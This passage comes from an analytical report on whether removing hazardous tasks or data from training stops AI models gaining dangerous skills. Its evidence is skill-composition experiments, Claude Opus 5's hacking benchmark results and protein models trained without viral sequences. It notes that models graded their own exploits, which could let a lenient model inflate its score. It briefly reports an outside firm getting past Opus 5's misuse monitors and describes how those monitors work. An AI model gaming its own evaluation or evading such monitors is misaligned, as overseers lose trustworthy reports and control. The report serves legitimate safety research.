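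But composition does not always require demonstrations. Pruthi and colleagues named the operations in the prompt, and Redhardt and colleagues found that their networks generalized about as well from an instruction in words as from examples. The person making the request then needs a list of steps instead of worked examples. Tong and colleagues analyse this case and show that a learner can carry out a task it was not trained on by following a plan made of familiar subtasks. The errors in each step add up, so if each of five steps goes wrong 2% of the time, the plan may fail up to 10% of the time.

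One unfamiliar step can spoil such a plan. Tong and colleagues tested a small language model on adding seven-digit numbers, after training it on six-digit addition and the other operations used in one of two plans. One plan used only operations the model had practised, and the model followed it more steadily. The other included intermediate seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, and following it gave worse results than answering directly. The researchers supplied both plans and did not study whether a model could find one itself, which is the harder part of many hazardous tasks.

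Real skills are also rarely neat chains with a fixed list of options. When someone breaks into a computer system, an early choice may affect several later steps, and a failed step may send the attacker back to the beginning. Chang and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem, in which one part of the input affects the answer by two different routes. The networks did not form a single internal representation of the intermediate result and generalized less well. Writing out the steps reduced the data needed, but solved the problem only when training included nearly all the combinations. Nobody knows the values of D and T for hacking, or whether the skill divides up in this way at all, so the figure of 86 tasks is not an estimate for any dangerous ability.

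Finally, the theorem establishes that a suitable learner exists, but the one in the proof is a statistical procedure designed for the purpose. A neural network trained in the ordinary way may behave quite differently, as the parity models without running answers did. Redhardt and colleagues narrow this gap somewhat. They held out 99% or more of the tasks in a large family and found that ordinary networks came to handle the missing ones as the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased. They also proved that a fairly small network can represent the general solution, but not that training will always find it.

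The existence of such a learner is still enough for the argument about filters, because a general guarantee would have to cover every learner that might train on the filtered tasks, including the one in the proof.

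## An experiment in which a language model learned to combine skills

The learner in the theorem masters a whole family of tasks from a small random sample, but an ordinary language model may not. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model could learn to combine skills it had practised only separately, and whether practice in combining one kind of skill would help it combine skills of another kind.

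### Functions with meaningless names

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and 25 short functions that each change a string of characters. One removes vowels, another doubles every letter, and another alternates between lower and upper case. Applied in that order, they turn "htoek" into "htk", then "hhttkk", then "hHtTkK". The functions had names such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the names what they did.

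In the first stage of training, the model learned all 25 functions one at a time. The researchers gave it a function's code and an input, and it reasoned its way to the output. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the questions, and trained the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. Later questions never included the code, so the model had to remember what each function's name meant.

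The second stage used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program gave each attempt 1 point if the final answer was correct and 0 if not, and training favoured the successful attempts without showing the model a worked solution.

In this stage, one copy of the model practised on single functions, another on pairs, and a third on a mix of the two. All three practised with only some of the functions. The researchers kept the rest for testing, so the test problems combined functions that the model had learned individually but never practised combining.

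Practice on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. It scored about 90% on single functions, but less than 25% on pairs and close to zero on chains of three to six. Practice on pairs, with or without single functions, worked much better. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though no training problem contained more than two functions.

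Practice on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems. Before the practice, more than half of the answers ignored the chain, for example by working out one function and stopping, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, no answer ignored the chain, and the most common failure was an error in working out a single function.

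The training method also mattered. The researchers trained another copy of the first-stage model to imitate its own correct answers to pairs, over several rounds. This copy scored 15% on held-out pairs and at most 2.6% on three functions, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning on the same pairs scored 64% and 27%. (The paper also describes the starting accuracy on three functions as "near-zero", which fits this comparison better than 5%.) A task filter could not have told the two copies apart, because it would have inspected the same problems for both.

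### From strings to arithmetic

In Countdown, a player has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic, using each number only once. If the numbers are 95, 14 and 18 and the target is 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14.

In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues trained some copies of the model on the basics of Countdown, presumably puzzles with two numbers, as well as on the string functions. They used only string tasks for reinforcement learning.

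| First-stage training in Countdown's basics | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy on three-number puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |
| Yes | None | About 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | About 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | About 35% |

Practice in combining string functions doubled the model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle, from 17% to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the same copy reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. The test had 128 puzzles at each level and 32 attempts at each puzzle, so the doubling is unlikely to be due to chance, although the smaller rise, from 17% to 20%, could be.

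If three-number Countdown puzzles were hazardous, a perfect task filter would have blocked them but allowed every string problem, because removing vowels and doubling letters are harmless. Training on the string problems would still have made the model twice as good at the blocked puzzles. To prevent this, the filter would have had to block all practice in combining skills, which would rule out most of the multi-step tasks that make a model useful.

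Blocking the basics would have worked much better. The copy that had practised combining string functions but had not learned Countdown's basics made no progress, so skill at combining did not help without the components. The parity models likewise fell to chance when a component was missing at one step. This is the most encouraging result for a developer, because a filter can look for components.

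A model may learn the components of a skill outside the filtered tasks. Llama could presumably add and subtract before the experiment began, so the copy that failed may have lacked practice with this kind of puzzle rather than arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models acquire many basic skills in mathematics and programming from the text they first train on. They think this may explain why another team's model improved at mathematics after practising logic puzzles. In subjects like these, a filter on later training tasks comes too late to withhold the components. It is more likely to work in subjects that the original text barely covers, where Yuan and colleagues expect less transfer.

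Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown directly and represented each solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. The models generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. But they learned balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeper, lopsided ones, and still had trouble with solutions such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

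### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new skills or only brings out skills it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue that current methods only bring out existing skills (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). They use a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Even a model that rarely succeeds at a problem will probably solve it if k is large enough. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should solve as many problems as the trained one when both get many attempts.

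In the researchers' tests, the trained models did better when k, the number of attempts at each problem, was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read one original model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

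Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests do little to make a model learn anything new, because the original model can already solve most of the problems with enough tries. Their string problems allow the same comparison at each level of difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the first-stage model shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but on longer chains it grew. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

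This is good evidence that the training did more than make existing solutions more frequent, although no finite number of attempts can prove that the first-stage model would never have found a solution. Task filters have a problem either way. If reinforcement learning adds skills, training on harmless tasks could add a hazardous one. If it only brings out existing skills, the model could already have a hazardous skill before filtering begins, and training on harmless tasks could make that skill more reliable.

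### Learning needs some early success

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) had less success in teaching a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve*, they taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five parts together. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had been trained only on the separate parts. The researchers describe these results as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

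Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely explanation. Qu taught three small models to rotate a string of five digits and to add three to its first digit. All three could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then helped only one model, whose accuracy on the combined problems rose to about 48%. Before this training, that model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes matter because a model that never succeeds receives no reward, which leaves reinforcement learning with no correct attempts to reinforce. The Llama model could already solve many pairs when it had enough attempts, which probably gave reinforcement learning the successes it needed.

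A few examples can provide that start. One of the two models that reinforcement learning had failed to help scored 6% after training on 100 example chains, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 45%. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect on chains of four string functions. Scores stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, but reached about 50% when a warm-up on chains came first. A filter that removes every chain of a certain kind may therefore prevent a model that has never completed such a chain from learning the skill, provided that the filter misses very few.

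Qu also tested models that had learned the rotation but not the addition. They scored zero on chains before and after reinforcement learning, much like the copy of Llama that had not learned Countdown's basics. But when such models were first trained on 300 examples of complete chains, in which the addition appeared only as one of the steps, reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%. Before the reinforcement learning, these models scored about zero on the addition by itself, although they used it correctly in some chains. A developer who tested the addition only by itself would have wrongly concluded that the models had not learned it.

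### Reusable modules

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same string functions and the same Llama model to study what a model learns from chains. They distinguish skills, such as removing vowels, from routing, which determines which earlier results each step receives. A third step might use only the first result, or it might join the first two together. They argue that training by imitation presents skills and routing in a few fixed arrangements, so the model does not learn to separate them. Reinforcement learning makes the model try variations, which helps it separate the two into reusable modules.

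The main comparison began with a model trained to imitate solutions to chains of three functions. On unseen chains of four, it scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single modules raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. Training on chains also improved accuracy on single functions by about 44 percentage points. To keep a model from learning a function, a filter would therefore have to block the longer tasks that contain it as well as the tasks devoted to it.

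Kong and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a model which has learned the modules can handle a new chain if training has included every local connection the chain needs. These connections can come from different tasks, as can the steps in the theorem.

Blocking every chain that contains a particular component works better than blocking a single chain. In one experiment, the researchers removed a third of the functions from reinforcement learning but left them in the earlier training. Accuracy on chains containing those functions was consistently lower. Practising the functions in chains largely restored accuracy on longer chains, but practising them by themselves did little.

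Yuan and colleagues' model combined functions that it had never practised combining, but it solved only about 30% of three-function problems. That finding is compatible with the result above if practice in combining carries over only partly to components left out of the practice. If so, keeping a dangerous component out of every chain would weaken the hazardous skill but not necessarily eliminate it.

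### Larger models and more realistic tasks

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic tasks may not capture the complexity of real reasoning. A string problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order, whereas someone breaking into a computer system has to work out both.

Some of the findings also hold in other settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested models from three families on inserting and deleting items in data structures. Training on single operations gave little or no help with mixed sequences, but training on sequences helped with both. A pilot study of models using software tools gave preliminary evidence of the same pattern. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each skill, but rarely on problems that needed two together. Yuan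 and colleagues attribute that failure to training that included no practice in combining skills.

*Composition-RL* (2026) describes models with 4 to 30 billion parameters that were trained on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. The improvement from pairs to longer chains is therefore not limited to string puzzles or to one small model. The transfer from string puzzles to Countdown matters more for task filters, but Yuan and colleagues showed it in only one model, with eight billion parameters, and between only two kinds of puzzle.

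## Claude Opus 5, a model not trained on cybersecurity tasks

Breaking into computers is a dangerous skill, unlike removing vowels or solving Countdown puzzles. In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a leading commercial model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to the model becoming more capable in general.

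Leaving out every task on a subject has the same aim as filtering them out. In the announcement, Anthropic does not explain how it decided which tasks counted as cybersecurity. This matters because much of cybersecurity overlaps with ordinary programming.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A software flaw is a mistake that makes a program misbehave on certain inputs. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 20-letter name but never checks the length. A 40-letter name will overwrite whatever the computer stored next to that space, and the program will probably crash. Anyone who notices the crash and traces its cause has found a flaw, and a programmer can often fix it with a line or two of code.

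An attacker has to do more than crash the program. An exploit uses the flaw to make the computer do something its owner did not allow, such as handing over a secret file or running the attacker's code. Modern software has several layers of protection against this, so the attacker may have to gain a little control over the program, use it to gain more, and repeat this until the attack works. Exploitation is therefore a composite task, and finding the flaw is only one component.

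*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes why this distinction mattered to Anthropic. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, could find complex flaws, but Anthropic was most concerned that it could turn flaws into building blocks and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Anthropic also treats the two skills differently when people use Opus 5. Anyone may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, because programmers routinely do this to make their own software safer. The company's safeguards block requests to write exploits. They also block requests to look for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have, because attackers do this more often than defenders.

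### Scores with the safeguards off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, compares it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for hacking at the time, and only vetted partners could use it. The testers switched off the safeguards, so the scores reflect what the models could do without Anthropic's restrictions.

Four of the tests cover different parts of an attack:

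- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source software. The model has to find a flaw without any hints and then take it as far towards an exploit as it can.
- The Firefox test supplies crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser. The model has 250 attempts to turn them into working exploits.
- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Each model made 410 attempts.
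- CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, consists of simulated attacks with many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of them.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox, attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
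| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The last column shows Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 as a percentage of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. On the Firefox test, for example, Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by 43.6 percentage points and Mythos 5 led it by 79.6, so the figure is 55%.

Anthropic has published two conflicting success rates for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model failed to find a flaw in 61.5% of targets, a success rate of 38.5%. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, gives 61.5% as the success rate, probably because someone copied the failure rate by mistake. The Opus 5 card also gives 38.5%. Even if 61.5% were correct, Opus 5 would have closed 97% of the gap.

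A more serious problem is that OSS-Fuzz may be nearly saturated. Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7% of the targets, and three strong models scored within a few points of each other. If so, the test cannot measure how far apart the models are.

Opus 5 comes less close to Mythos 5 when the model has to do more than find the flaw. OSS-Fuzz also grades how much control the model gains over the program, and the highest grade requires it to take over what the program does next. Opus 4.8 never reached that grade, while Opus 5 reached it on 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. Opus 5 therefore closed only 31% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, although the numbers are small.

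The Firefox scores follow a similar pattern. Opus 5 gained at least partial control of the program in 218 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos 5's 225. It turned 60% of those into a working exploit, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic interprets the similar totals as evidence that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. That seems wrong for this test, because the testers supplied the crashes. Partial control is better understood as an early stage of exploitation, at which Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5.

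Anthropic also ran ExploitGym, a collection of 869 known flaws. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that the gap widened when they had six hours. Each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so a model that judged leniently could have inflated its own score.

### Attacks on simulated networks

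The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave early versions of Opus 5 the broader task of attacking simulated networks. These networks contain weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts with access to the network and must move through a series of machines to reach a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

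Opus 5 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10 in the Institute's earlier test. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, and the Institute describes the two models and Mythos Preview as comparable.

No model completed Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had ever completed that attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

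The Institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and that the two Mythos models are similarly capable of this. If Anthropic did keep such tasks out of training, these attacks belong to the set (C \ S) ∩ H, the hazardous tasks a learner can do without having trained on them.

This finding is hard to reconcile with Opus 5's result on CyScenarioBench, which also consists of long attacks but on which the model closed the smallest share of the gap. The defences may explain the difference. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees with varying alertness to security. The Institute's networks record suspicious activity, but nothing acts on it, so a clumsy attacker can still succeed. A persistent agent that is good with computers may not need to write sophisticated exploits when the network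 is full of old software and reused passwords.

### What Opus 5 could have learned from text and debugging

These results demonstrate transfer only if Opus 5 acquired its hacking skills from training on other things. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, but it does not say it removed cybersecurity from the model's training.

Opus 5 first learned from an enormous amount of text, including public internet pages, private datasets and material generated by other models. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered this data but does not mention removing security material. The public internet has courses on hacking, detailed reports of old security flaws and discussions of how attackers exploited them. A model trained on such text learns about security even if it is never given an exploit to write. Practice on other tasks may then have taught Opus 5 to apply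 this knowledge, much as practice with string functions helped Yuan and colleagues' model only when it already knew the basics of Countdown.

Opus 5's training data may also have helped it on particular tests. The data runs to May 2026, and the flaws in the Firefox test had been fixed in a public release by early April, so the data could include descriptions of some of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, warn that tests based on known flaws make it hard to tell a new ability from a remembered solution. Irregular wrote its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so memory should matter least there. Opus 5 gained least on that test, but the scenarios also require more planning, so the smaller gain does not prove that it remembered answers to the other tests.

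A model can also learn hazardous skills from ordinary programming tasks. To fix a program that crashes on long names, it has to find the input that causes the crash and work out what the program overwrote. This exercise teaches the model to find flaws, but a filter that blocked it would remove a routine part of a programmer's job from training. Opus 5 improved most at coding, using computers and working on long projects, all of which would also help an attacker. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

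Even with these reservations, the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is informative because Anthropic says it avoided cybersecurity tasks for both. Anthropic released them eight weeks apart, and the success rate on Firefox exploits rose about sixfold. If Anthropic's account is accurate, something other than deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks must have caused most of that rise. Across these two models and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, hacking skill rises with general ability. Anthropic says it did not optimize Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity either, and that any such skill probably came from general ability. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges.

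Results from three models cannot show which part of training produced their cybersecurity skills. The skills could have come from better programming practice, more text about security, or a larger model learning more from the same text. Only the first explanation would involve transfer from harmless tasks that a task filter would allow.

### The missing comparison

The last column of the table can't be read as the share of Mythos 5's skill that a model can acquire without cybersecurity training, because that would require knowing that Mythos 5 had such training. Its system card describes its training data in almost the same general terms as the Opus 5 card does and reports its hacking results at length, but neither account specifies whether Anthropic trained it on cybersecurity tasks.

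Opus 5 may well also be a smaller model than Mythos 5, since Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5. Mythos 5 could therefore be better at exploits because it had relevant practice, because it is larger, or for some reason Anthropic has not made public.

Opus 5's success rate on each test is a value for *b*, the rate with the exclusion. Mythos 5's success rate cannot be used for *a*, the rate without the exclusion, because the two models also differ in other ways.

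Excluding cybersecurity tasks from training may still have made Opus 5 less dangerous. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of coding and office work but is well behind at writing exploits, which programmers rarely need to do. One would expect this gap if Opus 5 had learned to find flaws through debugging but had no training in exploiting them. thezvi also thinks Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks partly because it was not given the relevant training.

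However, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is also behind Mythos 5 in biology research, and does not say that it avoided training Opus 5 on biology. Opus 5 may simply be weaker in certain demanding fields. A small difference in general reliability would also have the largest effect in long attacks, since a single mistake can ruin all the earlier work.

Later models have not provided the missing comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the new Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, including OSS-Fuzz. The near-tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws therefore does not mean that models without cybersecurity training will keep up with the best models.

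### How Mythos Preview learned to write exploits

The same question about origins arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Anthropic restricted the model to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

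In several hundred attempts, the previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic trained for them directly.

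A jump like this would not require special training. Suppose that an exploit takes ten steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete about 0.6% of its exploits. If general improvements raise its success rate at each step to 95%, it will complete about 60%. Direct training could produce the same result, so the size of the jump does not favour either explanation.

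Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train a model to write exploits could be true even if the model's thousands of programming tasks included some security exercises. Its later statement that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on such tasks is stronger.

Opus 5 is therefore a partial test of Carlini and colleagues' account. If general improvements are enough, a later model trained without cybersecurity tasks should eventually reach Mythos Preview's level.

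| Test and measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full control | 12 | 4 |
| ExploitBench, average score out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.14 |
| Firefox, attempts that produced a working exploit | 70.8% | 52.4% |

Less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced, Opus 5 had caught up with it at finding flaws and at the intermediate stages of an exploit that ExploitBench measures, but was still well behind at completing exploits in the other two tests. General improvements can evidently produce most of what made Mythos Preview alarming, which makes Anthropic's explanation more believable. Millidge's suspicion could still be true of the rest, since direct practice would probably help most with the final steps, but only Anthropic's training records could settle the question.

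Results from outside Anthropic are consistent with a broad trend but do not establish its cause. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. In later tests of Mythos 5, the Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest model available to the general public, though it trailed both Mythos models on expert-level tasks. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 points out of 16, slightly below Opus 4.8's 5.56. The similar scores could mean that hacking skill comes with general ability, or that both companies' training data contained similar security material.

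### Trying to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7

Anthropic took a more active approach than avoiding cybersecurity tasks when it trained Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. It experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them more than its other abilities. The Opus 4.7 announcement does not describe the method or how well it worked.

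The published scores are only weak evidence about whether exploitation skill follows from programming skill. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, but it produced a working Firefox exploit in only 1.2% of attempts, close to the earlier model's two successes in several hundred. If exploitation simply followed programming skill, the improvement might have been larger. But both rates are so near zero that the test could have missed progress in the earlier stages of exploitation, and Opus 4.7 did gain at least partial control of the program in 35.2% of attempts.

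On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, however, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, while *Section 3*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives 67% for Opus 4.6. The six-point difference is weak evidence that the skill rose despite the attempt to reduce it, because the scores come from different reports and Anthropic may have changed the test's settings between them. As with Opus 5, the model needs to be compared with a copy trained without the intervention.

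Any reduction in skill from the experiment did not last long in the Opus series. Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 gained partial control in 68.8% of the Firefox attempts and produced a working exploit in 8.8%. Anthropic says it avoided cybersecurity tasks when training Opus 4.8, but does not say whether it tried again to reduce the skill.

### Safeguards based on test scores

Although Opus 5 was not trained on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic gave its ordinary users safeguards that resemble those of Fable 5. It cited test results that put the model above Opus 4.8 and in some cases close to Mythos 5. A program monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. When it detects a possible attack, a second AI model helps decide whether to block the exchange.

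These safeguards were necessary because leaving out the tasks did not keep the model from acquiring the skill. Anthropic does not expect them to be perfectly robust. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours trying to get around them and completed one of the forbidden test tasks, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work readily on others.

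## Protein models trained without viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for Opus 5. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained the same model with and without viral proteins, at several sizes. They therefore have both *a*, the score without the exclusion, and *b*, the score with it.

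### Guessing the hidden letters of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters and call each position a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does.

A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. The training program hides some of the letters, and the model predicts them from the rest. The training data doesn't include what the proteins do, but the model learns regularities that improve its predictions. For example, residues buried inside a folded protein tend to repel water.

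The same guesses can help predict the effect of a mutation, which replaces one residue with another. A researcher hides the residue and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the new and the original letter:

s = ln p(new) − ln p(original).

If the model gives the original letter a probability of 30% and two replacements 15% and 3%, the replacements score −0.69 and −2.30, so the model ranks the 3% replacement as more damaging.

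Each string is both a piece of data and a training task, so filtering the viral strings out of the data has the same effect as a task filter that blocks every exercise about a virus.

### Why developers leave viruses out

*Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* explains that a virus's small genome contains nearly everything the virus needs to interact with its host, evade the immune system and spread. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity could help vaccine designers prepare for new variants, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, similarly says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed for a bioweapon is also needed for an antidote or a vaccine.

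The benefits are already substantial. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used another kind of AI model to predict the structures of proteins from 2,812 viruses. They accurately predicted where certain viral enzymes cut other proteins, which is useful because antiviral drugs target these enzymes.

Two released models were trained without some viral data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. According to NVIDIA, which helped develop Evo 2, the training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

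ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have done if it had been trained on those viruses. Better evidence is important because developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters openly (AI Security Institute, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026).

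### Five sizes and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 49.5 million sequences. Four filters removed progressively larger parts of it:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
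| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers trained 23 models, one on the full set and one on each filtered set at every model size, except that at the largest size they used only the two broadest filters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same amount of text, so filtering out viruses did not reduce the amount of training.

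Three tests measured what the models had learned. In the first, the models predicted hidden residues in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins. The second compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements from 31 sets of experiments, or assays, on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral proteins. Its score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The third used the models' internal activity to predict which residues touch in the folded protein, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

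None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links such scores to biological risk for this class of model.

### The share that arrived without viral data

From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in rank correlation on viral mutations. The models trained without any viral sequences gained 0.071. The share of the improvement that did not require viral data was therefore

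0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%.

On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 0.231, or 99% of the 0.232 gained by the unfiltered models. Excluding viral proteins from training removed most of the improvement on viral proteins but almost none of it on others.

The smallest model is a reasonable choice for *c*, the floor, because at that size the filter changed the viral score by only 0.001. At the largest size, *a* − *b* was 0.124 and *b* − *c* was 0.071, so *b* − *c* was 36% of the total improvement, *a* − *c*. The smallest model may already have had some ability that applies to viruses, so the 36% is a share of the improvement with size, not of the largest model's total ability on viral proteins.

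The 95% interval, 13% to 60%, is wide but excludes both no transfer and complete transfer. It does not include chance variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each model only once.

Some of the 36% may come from virus-like proteins left in the training data, which is closer to a leak than to transfer. The filter used for this calculation removed every protein labelled as viral but kept about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. Animal genomes, for instance, contain remnants of ancient retroviruses. A filter that checks only whether a protein comes from a virus would correctly keep proteins like these, but a model can still learn a good deal about viruses from them. Removing all 1.9 million as well increased the largest model's loss on hidden viral residues by about half.

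### Larger models lost more

The damage from removing all viral sequences grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Fall in probability given to the correct hidden residue | Change in rank correlation on mutations | Change in accuracy on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1% | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | 2% | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 7% | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
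| 650 million | 12% | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 16% | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

The probabilities are geometric means, and all the figures are for viral proteins. On mutations, only the losses at the two largest sizes are statistically significant.

Small models perform poorly on viral proteins with or without viral training data, so filtering out that data makes little difference. Larger models learn more from viral sequences, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, as researchers have also found with language models. The gap also grew as training went on. Maiwald and colleagues trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, so they expect longer training to widen it further.

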